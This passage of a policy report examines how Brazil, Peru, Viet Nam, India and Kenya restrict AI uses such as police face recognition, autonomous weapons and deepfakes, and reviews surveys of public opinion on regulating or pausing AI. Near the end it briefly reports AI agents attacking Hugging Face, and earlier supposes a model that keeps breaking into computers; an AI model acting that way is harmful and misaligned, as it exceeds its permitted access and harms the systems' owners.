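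Brazil's list is the most demanding of the five, but it is part of a bill that has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. The Chamber's leaders planned a vote for 27 May 2026 but postponed it over political deadlock, disputed clauses and the election calendar (TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026)). As of 5 November, the deputy in charge had not delivered his opinion, and no date had been set for a vote (The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026)). If the Chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect two years after publication, so those parts could hardly apply before the end of 2028.

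The Senate's text bans live face recognition in public places, with four exceptions. Police could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's permission; to look for victims and missing people or respond to a grave threat to life; to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison; and to recapture fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. The last exception covers most of what Brazilian police already do with the technology.

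Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil* lists autonomous weapons among the systems that the Senate voted to prohibit. But the bill does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban would bind the police and private companies but not the army. Peru's rules similarly forbid autonomous lethal systems only in civilian life. At the UN, both countries' governments have supported a treaty that would restrict their armed forces, and Brazil helped lead the proposal in Geneva. Neither legislature has yet imposed that limit alone, which is consistent with supporting a treaty, since a government may reasonably want its rivals to accept the same limit.

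Peru comes closest to enacting UNESCO's recommendation, because its rules explicitly mention mass surveillance. They forbid it where it has no legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights. A government with a majority in Congress can pass a law that provides the legal basis, which leaves a judge to decide whether the effect is disproportionate.

In India and Kenya, the restrictions on the state come from data protection law. Kenya's act gives people a right not to face a significant decision made by software alone, unless they consent, a contract requires it or a law authorises it. The act exempts data processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest, and "public interest" could cover most policing. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt any state agency on grounds such as security and public order.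 Most of the Indian act's duties do not take effect until May 2027.

### No limits on capability

None of the five has a compute threshold or bans building a model because of its capabilities. Brazil's bill would put extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it gives no FLOP figure and the duties are not bans. Viet Nam's law instead directs the state to give priority to building general-purpose and Vietnamese-language models, and it sets up a fund that may accept losses in doing so.

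The African Union's position is similar. Its Continental AI Strategy, which African ministers endorsed in July 2024, is a non-binding plan for 2025 to 2030. It encourages governments to invest in data, computing power and skills, and to adapt their laws to risks such as bias, disinformation and surveillance. It contains no agreed list of forbidden uses and no compute threshold. The Union's older Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data is binding, and has been in force since 2023 for the minority of members that have ratified it. It restricts decisions made by software alone. It lets governments process personal data for state security and criminal investigation if they first pass a legal act on the advice of their data protection authority, which is stricter than Viet Nam's blanket exclusion.

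The absence of capability limits from these laws is only weak evidence that developing countries oppose such limits. None of the five countries has a developer near the frontier, so a limit in national law would restrict nobody today. Even the EU and California, which have set compute thresholds, do not ban models above them.

Governments that import AI have instead given themselves control over what enters their markets. In Viet Nam, a high-risk system must be assessed before it goes into service, and the authorities can order its suspension or recall after a serious incident. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact in the country, so officials have someone to send orders to. A ministry could use those powers against a foreign model that kept breaking into other people's computers, without first agreeing on any threshold. But the law classifies systems by their effects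 and the sector they serve, so a very capable model in an ordinary office product might never count as high-risk.

### Impersonation

All five countries have some rule against passing software or fake recordings off as a real person, although the rules differ in whom they restrict. Viet Nam's is the broadest. Article 11 requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, and to put machine-readable marks in generated sound, images and video. Anyone who uses AI professionally to imitate a real person's face or voice must add an easily recognisable label, with looser rules for films and art. A government decree on labelling, watermarking and other details took effect on 1 May 2026, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026).

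The duty to disclose is a rule on the system's behaviour. It applies "unless otherwise provided for by law", so a later law could let the police run undisclosed bots. Article 7 also bans false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. An official could apply that ban to a satirical video of a minister as easily as to a fake order to evacuate a city.

Brazil has restricted deepfakes through its electoral court rather than its AI bill. In 2024 the court banned them from campaigns, even when the person imitated had agreed, and barred campaign bots from simulating a conversation with a candidate. Offenders can lose their candidacy or office. When Congress postponed the AI bill, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the court's AI requirements applied immediately in the 2026 elections.

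Since February 2026, India has required social media platforms to label synthetic media, attach information about its origin and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. A platform that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The rules do not require chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots. Peru and Kenya rely mainly on criminal law. In 2025 Peru made the use of AI an aggravating factor in crimes such as identity fraud. Kenya's 2018 cybercrime act punishes the dishonest use of another person's identifying features with up to three years in prison, whether or not AI was involved.

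Developing countries enacted these use-based prohibitions on deepfakes quickly by the standards of AI legislation. Few governments had a reason to resist them, because deepfakes embarrass politicians and the burden falls on platforms and criminals. Governments' support for these rules is little evidence of how they would treat a ban on their own conduct.

### How exemptions empty a ban

ARTICLE 19 (2024), an international organisation that campaigns for free expression, studied bans on AI, focusing on face recognition by police. Most of the enacted bans it found were in American cities, starting with San Francisco in 2019, and several had exceptions for criminal investigations or missing people. Some cities later reversed their bans. ARTICLE 19 warns that exemptions "can swallow any rule", because they allow the technology where a mistake does the most damage, such as in an arrest. How much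 a ban still prohibits depends on who decides that an exemption applies, how much discretion they have and what safeguards follow.

Even a narrow exemption for finding missing children can require a broad system. To find one child in a station, the software has to measure the face of everyone who walks through it. The city must therefore buy the cameras, connect them and keep them running, even though it will rarely need them for this purpose. An officer would then only have to load a different list of faces to search for people who attended a protest. ARTICLE 19 concludes that searches for missing children fail the tests of necessity and proportionality, since police have less intrusive ways to look for a child. A parent may disagree, and ARTICLE 19 concedes that the public often accepts these technologies against crime while objecting to them in shops.

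Brazil's bill does better than the rest on ARTICLE 19's questions. A judge decides in investigation cases, and the bill limits which crimes qualify. In Viet Nam, the security agencies would in practice judge for themselves whether a system serves only security. Kenya's exemption requires that the processing be necessary, but officials make that judgement first, and a court can review it only after someone finds out about the processing.

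A weak ban can also be worse than none. ARTICLE 19 notes that permissive regulation may encourage a practice by making it legitimate. A Peruvian ministry that had hesitated to buy live face recognition could now ask Congress for a legal basis and present the system as compliant.

### What governments that endorsed the text use

Steven Feldstein published the best-known count of countries using AI surveillance in 2019 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. He searched news reports, company documents, academic work and other public sources on 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75 of them. Sixty-four used face recognition, 56 had "safe city" platforms that link cameras and other sensors to a command centre, and 52 used AI in policing. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32.

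Feldstein counted countries that used the technology lawfully as well as those that abused it, so his total is not a list of governments that practise mass surveillance. It also misses systems that no public source mentions. The technology was present in 51 percent of rich democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Still, two years before UNESCO adopted its text, many of the states that would agree to it already had equipment that could be used for the mass surveillance it rejects.

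Spending is better documented in a few countries. In 2023, researchers led by Tony Roberts for the Institute of Development Studies in Britain traced surveillance contracts in Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. Nigeria had spent the most, at least $2.7 billion on known contracts between 2013 and 2022, or about $12 per Nigerian. Those contracts covered phone and internet interception and biometric identity systems as well as cameras, so only part of the money paid for AI.

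Some governments have said how their police use these systems, which purchases alone do not show. Uganda's police bought a $126 million camera network from the Chinese company Huawei. After protests in November 2020 over the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition candidate for president, the police said its cameras and face recognition had helped them arrest more than 800 suspects. A year later, Uganda was among the states that accepted UNESCO's text. India's home minister told parliament in March 2020 that face-recognition software had used photographs from driving licences and voter cards to identify over 1,100 people after riots in Delhi. Delhi's police were still using such software in 2022, when they told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, that they treated 80 percent similarity as a match.

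The research network Rede de Observatórios da Segurança counted 151 arrests through face recognition in four Brazilian states between March and October 2019. Of the 42 people whose race it could establish, 38 were Black. About half of the arrests were in Bahia, where roughly four in five residents are Black, so the figure does not by itself measure the software's bias, but it does show that mistakes would fall mostly on Black people. São Paulo has since installed about 20,000 cameras with face recognition, after Brazil endorsed the UNESCO text and while the Brazilian Senate was drafting limits on the practice.

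These cases are strong evidence that a government's rejection of an AI use in an international text does not mean it will give up that use at home. Viet Nam's list of bans omits the two uses that UNESCO names, and Uganda and India had recently used face recognition to identify large numbers of people after unrest. A government's international position is a better guide to what will happen at home when the people who would have to stop are criminals or foreign companies, as with impersonation, and perhaps also when the government has never had the technology.

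Endorsing the UNESCO text can still matter later, because campaigners can quote it to a court or a parliament. Brazil's senators did write a ban on social scoring by public bodies, but Europe's law was also an obvious model, so the UNESCO text may have had little to do with it.

### The reply on crime and terrorism

Governments that use these systems say they protect people from violence, and some have good reason to worry. In September 2013 gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabaab killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. The following year Kenya commissioned the telephone company Safaricom to build a network of about 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa, using Huawei equipment. In a city with few detectives and no reliable address register, facial recognition may be the only quick way to find a fugitive. Interior ministers can also argue that rich countries use the same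 tools, and Feldstein's figures support this.

The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. Huawei claimed that crime in the areas its Kenyan system covered fell by 46 percent in 2015. In 2019, two researchers at CSIS, an American policy institute, compared this claim with Kenyan police figures and found a much smaller fall that did not last, with more reported crime in Nairobi in 2017 than before the installation. Reported crime also depends on how willing people are to go to the police, so neither set of figures is enough to establish what effect the cameras had.

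Searching crowds for wanted people can produce far more false alerts than correct ones, even when the software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a city's cameras scan a million faces a day and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. If 20 wanted people pass and it spots 18 of them, the police receive about 1,018 alerts, of which fewer than 2 in 100 are correct. Software with a tenth of that error rate would still produce about 100 false alerts. Officers can compare the photographs before stopping anyone, but only if they have the time and are willing to do it.

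ARTICLE 19 advises campaigners not to rest their case on error rates, because better software weakens that objection and a system that never makes a mistake is also better for tracking critics. When governments cite terrorism, ARTICLE 19 says they should have to show that the technology is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. Few interior ministries have published such evidence.

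### Who could enforce a ban

Even a well-drafted ban needs someone who can investigate the police. Cai and Guan describe a shortage of officials who can evaluate AI. That shortage matters especially here because the agency under investigation holds the logs. ARTICLE 19 adds that companies take advantage of weak institutions. They describe a social problem as a lack of data, then sell or donate a system to supply the data. Gifts and free trials may escape public scrutiny because they do not go through procurement. ARTICLE 19 therefore wants governments to announce systems, including donated ones, before acquiring them. Its evidence comes largely from the United States, although it also interviewed campaigners elsewhere.

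The regulators in the five countries are in different positions. Viet Nam's Ministry of Science and Technology has to both promote and regulate AI. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that only Brazil's executive may propose new administrative bodies. The government therefore sent Congress a second bill in December 2025 that would make the data protection authority the coordinator of AI rules. Both bills still have to pass. Meanwhile, the authority has been supervising three companies' trials of new products. TozziniFreire describes the companies as making tools for AI security, railways and medicine. None of the trials involves the police.

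Courts have sometimes acted where regulators could not. In 2021 a São Paulo court ordered ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line, to pay damages for using cameras to read passengers' reactions to advertisements. In October of that year Kenya's High Court found that the government had rolled out a national digital identity card without the impact assessment that the Data Protection Act requires, and ordered it to carry one out. The judge did not forbid the card, and in 2023 the government introduced a new digital identity scheme to replace it.

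## What surveys show about public opinion

Opinion polls are the best evidence of what citizens want, since laws and UN votes show what governments will accept. Pollsters in developing countries have mostly asked whether people like AI, trust it or fear for their jobs, and have asked much less often about banning particular uses. As of late 2026, no poll of a national sample in a developing country appears to have asked about limiting AI capability.

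### Who the surveys reach

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the most useful recent figures for comparing richer and poorer countries. Between February and May 2026 it surveyed more than 42,000 adults in 37 countries. Its report, *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), divides 36 of them into 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries. All the middle-income countries except Mexico and Turkey belong to the Group of 77, so their results are a fair guide to the larger developing countries, but not to the poorest, because Pew included no low-income country.

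For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025. It interviewed people face to face in 12 of them, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which can reach people who have no internet connection. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. That survey reached a narrower public because it drew its respondents from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys.

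The two methods give opposite results on whether people in richer or poorer countries are more familiar with AI. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 64 percent of people in emerging economies rated themselves as AI-literate, against 46 percent in advanced ones, and people in emerging economies were also more likely to have had training in AI. In Pew's middle-income countries, a median of 27 percent had heard or read a lot about AI, against 50 percent in the high-income ones, and 28 percent had heard nothing at all, against 9 percent. These results can both be right, because an online panel in Lagos reaches students and office workers who use chatbots, while door-to-door interviewers also meet people who have never heard of them.

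For the 2025 edition of its yearly AI Monitor, the French polling company Ipsos interviewed about 23,000 adults in 30 countries, mostly online. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Peru and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. In India it conducts most interviews in person, but only in towns and cities. Ipsos (2026) also ran a survey for Google in 21 countries, entirely online. It recruited some of those respondents while they were browsing other websites, a method called "river sampling".

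Two other projects set out to represent the whole world. The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, from the UN's development agency, UNDP, covered 21 countries with 63 percent of the world's population, in 36 languages. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public views on AI, runs a survey series called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. For the next round, on sharing the wealth that AI creates, its *Built on Shared Knowledge* gives a sample of 1,041 people in 64 countries. That is an average of about 16 people per country, so a figure for Kenya alone would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

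| Survey | Fieldwork | Size | Whom it reaches in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February–May 2026 | 42,000 people, 37 countries | Adults nationally, in middle-income countries |
| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024–January 2025 | 48,000 people, 47 countries | Internet users on survey panels |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | March–April 2025 | 23,000 people, 30 countries | Mostly city people and internet users |
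| Ipsos for Google | September–October 2025 | 21,000 people, 21 countries | Internet users |
| Global Dialogues, eighth round | Published 2026 | 1,041 people, 64 countries | Too few in any one country to report |

Online sampling could explain much of the optimism about AI that pollsters find in poorer countries. Suppose that 45 percent of a country's adults are online and 60 percent of them trust AI. Among adults who are offline, 20 percent trust it and most have no opinion. Trust nationally is then 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 20 = 38 percent, but an online poll would find 60 percent. In the Melbourne study, three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced ones. A gap in internet access as large as in this invented example could account for the whole difference.

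Online polls may also exaggerate fear of AI, because the people they miss may be undecided about it. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in many middle-income countries, people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, largely because people with less education and lower incomes were more often unsure.

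### Less worried, but not more excited

Pew found that a median of 31 percent of people in middle-income countries were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 40 percent in high-income countries. The shares who were more excited than concerned were almost the same, at 13 and 14 percent, and many people in both groups felt both concern and excitement. These figures do not support the common claim that people in developing countries are enthusiastic about AI.

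Worry about work follows a similar pattern. Across high-income countries, a median of 55 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 36 percent in middle-income countries, where 34 percent were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, the figures are roughly 71 and 55 percent, which suggests that uncertainty explains only a small part of the gap. This calculation is rough because the medians for different answers may come from different countries.

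Polls can find much more positive views of AI when they ask a different question. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were excited than worried, according to 444's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026). Pew lets people answer that they are equally excited and concerned, and a median of 41 percent did. Someone in Nairobi who likes her phone's translation app but worries about her brother's call-centre job might tell Gallup that she feels positive and tell Pew that she is equally excited and concerned.

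Questions about benefits produce the highest figures. The UNDP survey found that 70 percent of people in countries with low or medium human development expected AI to make them more productive. The sponsor's interests can also affect what a survey asks. The survey for Google asked people to choose between advancing AI and protecting the industries it affects, and they preferred advancing it. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in 11 advanced economies that gave respondents different stories. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when firms in the story cut jobs without earning more, and fell sharply when the story included new jobs.

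### Who should make the rules

People in developing countries want AI to be regulated. In an October 2023 survey of seven countries, including Brazil, India, South Africa and China, majorities in every country supported government regulation of AI (Project Liberty, 2024). In the Melbourne study, 70 percent of all respondents thought regulation was necessary, though people in emerging economies were more likely than others to think existing safeguards were adequate. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that nearly half the participants in one Global Dialogues round wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps.

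None of these answers amounts to support for a ban, because a Brazilian who says they favour regulation may want labels on deepfakes, a cap on training, or only for companies to pay for mistakes.

People's trust in their government to regulate AI varies more across countries than their support for regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 81 percent of people in Singapore trust their own government to regulate AI, compared with 76 percent in Indonesia and 31 percent in the United States. High trust could make a ban on police surveillance less popular, because people who trust the authorities see less need to restrain them.

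Trust in foreign governments also matters for a treaty. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 34 percent did not. Majorities trusted the EU in Nigeria, Indonesia and Kenya, but a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. People were more likely to trust the EU or their own country than the United States or China. The MIRI draft treaty would give the United States and China control of its training cap, so the public might be less willing to accept its governing council than the cap itself.

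### Autonomous weapons, surveillance and deepfakes

The best evidence on a specific use of AI is several years old. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned Ipsos surveys on autonomous weapons in 26 countries in December 2018 and in 28 countries two years later. Ipsos told respondents that these weapons pick and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones that people control. About six in ten respondents opposed using them in war and about a fifth were in favour.

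India was the exception, with about half of respondents supporting the weapons and a smaller share opposing them. This fits the Indian government's vote against the first UN resolution in 2023. Indians live beside two nuclear-armed rivals and may well see the weapons as protection. But Ipsos polled online, so its Indian respondents were mostly educated city dwellers, and rural Indians' views are unknown. Both surveys also predate the heavy use of drones in Ukraine and Sudan.

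The wording probably raised opposition a little, because it mentioned that the UN was reviewing the moral implications of the weapons. It did not mention rivals. In survey experiments published in 2016 by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they thought that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Indians might also become more willing if a question mentioned Pakistan or China. A question about a treaty that also bound those two countries might make them less willing, and would be closer to what governments are discussing in Geneva.

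Most of the available survey questions on surveillance are not about AI. Between 2016 and 2018, Afrobarometer, a network that conducts face-to-face surveys across Africa, asked people in 34 countries to choose between two statements. One supported government monitoring of private communications to make sure nobody was plotting violence, and the other defended the right to communicate in private. Around four in ten chose monitoring. For a 2023 report on policing, the campaign group Common Cause and the research centre CSDS surveyed nearly 10,000 people in 12 Indian states and territories and found substantial support for police cameras.

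These results weaken the prediction that citizens will want much stricter limits on surveillance than their governments do. A sizeable minority in Africa accepted phone monitoring for security reasons, even when the question offered privacy as the alternative. Neither survey covered live face recognition of everyone in a street, which people might like less than a camera outside a bank. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* is closer to the subject. In late 2023 its researchers asked over 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including Kenya, India, Pakistan and Indonesia, about using AI in justice and immigration. But people can dislike these uses without wanting the law to ban them.

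Public demand for laws is strongest for deepfakes. In the Melbourne study, 87 percent of respondents wanted stronger laws against misinformation made with AI. The question included no drawbacks, such as an official using the law against satire, and few people would defend being deceived. A poll on banning AI-assisted scams would be of little use for the same reason, because fraud is already a crime and almost everyone would support the ban.

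### Pausing AI and banning superintelligence

Pollsters asked the clearest question about limiting AI capability only in rich countries. In mid-September 2026 the British firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany for the news organisation Politico. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that about half agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause further work to reduce the risks, from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. Between 30 and 40 percent wanted development to continue for the sake of "significant benefits".

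Over half the respondents in each country also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll took place just after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI and a public warning from a researcher who had left Anthropic, so alarm may have been at a peak.

American polls from the same autumn show how much the choice of words matters.

| Poll | What people were choosing between | Result |
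|---|---|---|
| Public First, six rich countries, September 2026 | Pausing because AI is good enough now, or continuing for significant benefits | 45–51% for a pause, 30–40% for continuing |
| CBS News, United States, September 2026 | Slowing AI development, or stopping it | Slowing, but not stopping |
| Poll of US voters, October 2026 | Supporting or opposing companies that build superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |

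CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The Public First poll made people choose between pausing and continuing, so those who wanted a slowdown may have picked the pause as the closer option. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the result on superintelligence. A voter could oppose the companies that want to build superintelligence without wanting any limit on ordinary chatbots, or without trusting the government to impose one.

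The phrase "good enough" combines a judgement about today's AI with a preference about the future, which would cause particular trouble in developing countries. A chatbot that works well in English may make constant mistakes in Yoruba, so a Nigerian could fear the risks and still say AI is not good enough. Respondents to the same poll were also asked whether it was acceptable for their country to fall behind others in AI if that meant a safer approach, and majorities in several countries agreed. Most Nigerians would probably understand that question differently, because their country is already far behind.

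*AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, above immigration and energy security. This suggests interest in AI, but a person can rank it as a top concern because of jobs and still want more of it in schools. Public First already polls in developing countries, so it could have asked people there about a pause.

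### A use and a capability in the same country

Surveys in developing countries have not yet asked about limits on AI capability, so support for those limits cannot be compared with support for bans on AI uses within any one of these countries. Britain has a figure for each, though they are almost eight years apart. In December 2018, 54 percent of British respondents told Ipsos that they opposed autonomous weapons in war. In September 2026, 51 percent of British respondents chose a pause in AI development.

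These two polls are not enough to conclude that the British slightly prefer limits on uses to limits on capability. Sampling error alone could move the gap by about four points in either direction. The questions also differed: Ipsos asked how people felt about a weapon, while Public First asked them to weigh a pause against lost benefits. The Ipsos poll also took place before most people had used a chatbot.

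Two separate polls also cannot show how many people want both limits. With support at 54 percent in one poll and 51 percent in the other, the overlap could be anywhere from 5 to 51 percent of the public. At the low end, the two bans would have almost entirely different supporters. At the high end, nearly everyone who wanted a pause would also oppose the weapons, and campaigners could gain from proposing the two together. Finding out where the overlap falls would require a survey that asks the same people both questions.

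Even this weak comparison is impossible for India, because there is a figure for autonomous weapons, from an urban online sample, but none for a pause.

### Whether optimists oppose bans

Surveys on autonomous weapons give little support to the common expectation that people who are more optimistic about AI will be less willing to restrict it. In Ipsos's yearly surveys, people in China and India are more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Western Europe. Yet about 60 percent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons in 2018, a larger share than in the United States or Britain, while about half of Indians supported them. Attitudes to war and to neighbouring countries probably affect these views more than attitudes to AI do.

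Optimism might matter more for a cap on capability, because a cap could take away what people hope for. But American evidence suggests the effect is limited, since Americans in the CBS poll were optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring and still wanted to slow it down. Perhaps they expected to get the advances anyway, a little later. People who already wait longer for new medicines might mind a delay more.

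Opinion in developing countries may also change as more people hear about AI. In about half of the countries in Pew's 2026 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. Awareness has risen since 2025 in four of the middle-income countries for which Pew has earlier figures. Pew finished interviewing in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the survey could not measure whether people in Ghana or Peru heard about the attack or what they thought of it.

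### A survey that would settle the matter

A useful survey would ask the same people one question about an AI use and one about an AI capability, in random order. It should include a country with no AI industry, such as Kenya; one with plans for its own models, such as India; a low-income country, such as Uganda; and, for comparison, a rich country, such as Britain. Interviewers would visit homes in both villages and cities and offer "don't know" as an answer.

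Survey questions need to describe things people can picture. To ask about banning a use, interviewers could describe a law that stops the police from using cameras to identify everyone who walks down a street. To ask about limiting capability, they could describe an agreement between countries that no company may build AI more powerful than today's until independent scientists agree that people can control it. "Superintelligence" has no familiar equivalent in many languages, and in some countries a quarter or more of respondents will never have heard of AI, so everyone should first hear the same short explanation.

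Half the sample, chosen at random, would also hear the possible drawbacks of each rule: the police might take longer to catch criminals, and newer AI might reach their country later or at a higher price. Some American pollsters already do something similar. AIPI, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) and paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each.

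If 2,000 people in a country were split into two halves of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 4.4 percentage points in a simple random sample. Interviewers usually question several people in the same village, who tend to think alike, and this could raise the margin to about six points. If support for the cap fell from 60 percent to 45 percent when people were told they could lose access, that would be good evidence that the public shares its officials' fear. A fall to 57 percent would be too small to distinguish from chance. A third version of the question could add that poorer countries would get today's best models in return, to test whether the kind of bargain that worked for ozone also appeals to voters.

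People in some countries may be afraid to criticise the police. For the question about the police, researchers can protect respondents by asking only how many statements on a list they agree with. A random half would get three harmless statements, and the rest would get the same three plus a statement that the police should not be allowed to track everyone by camera. If the first group agreed with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 50 percent would support the limit, but interviewers would not know which respondents did.
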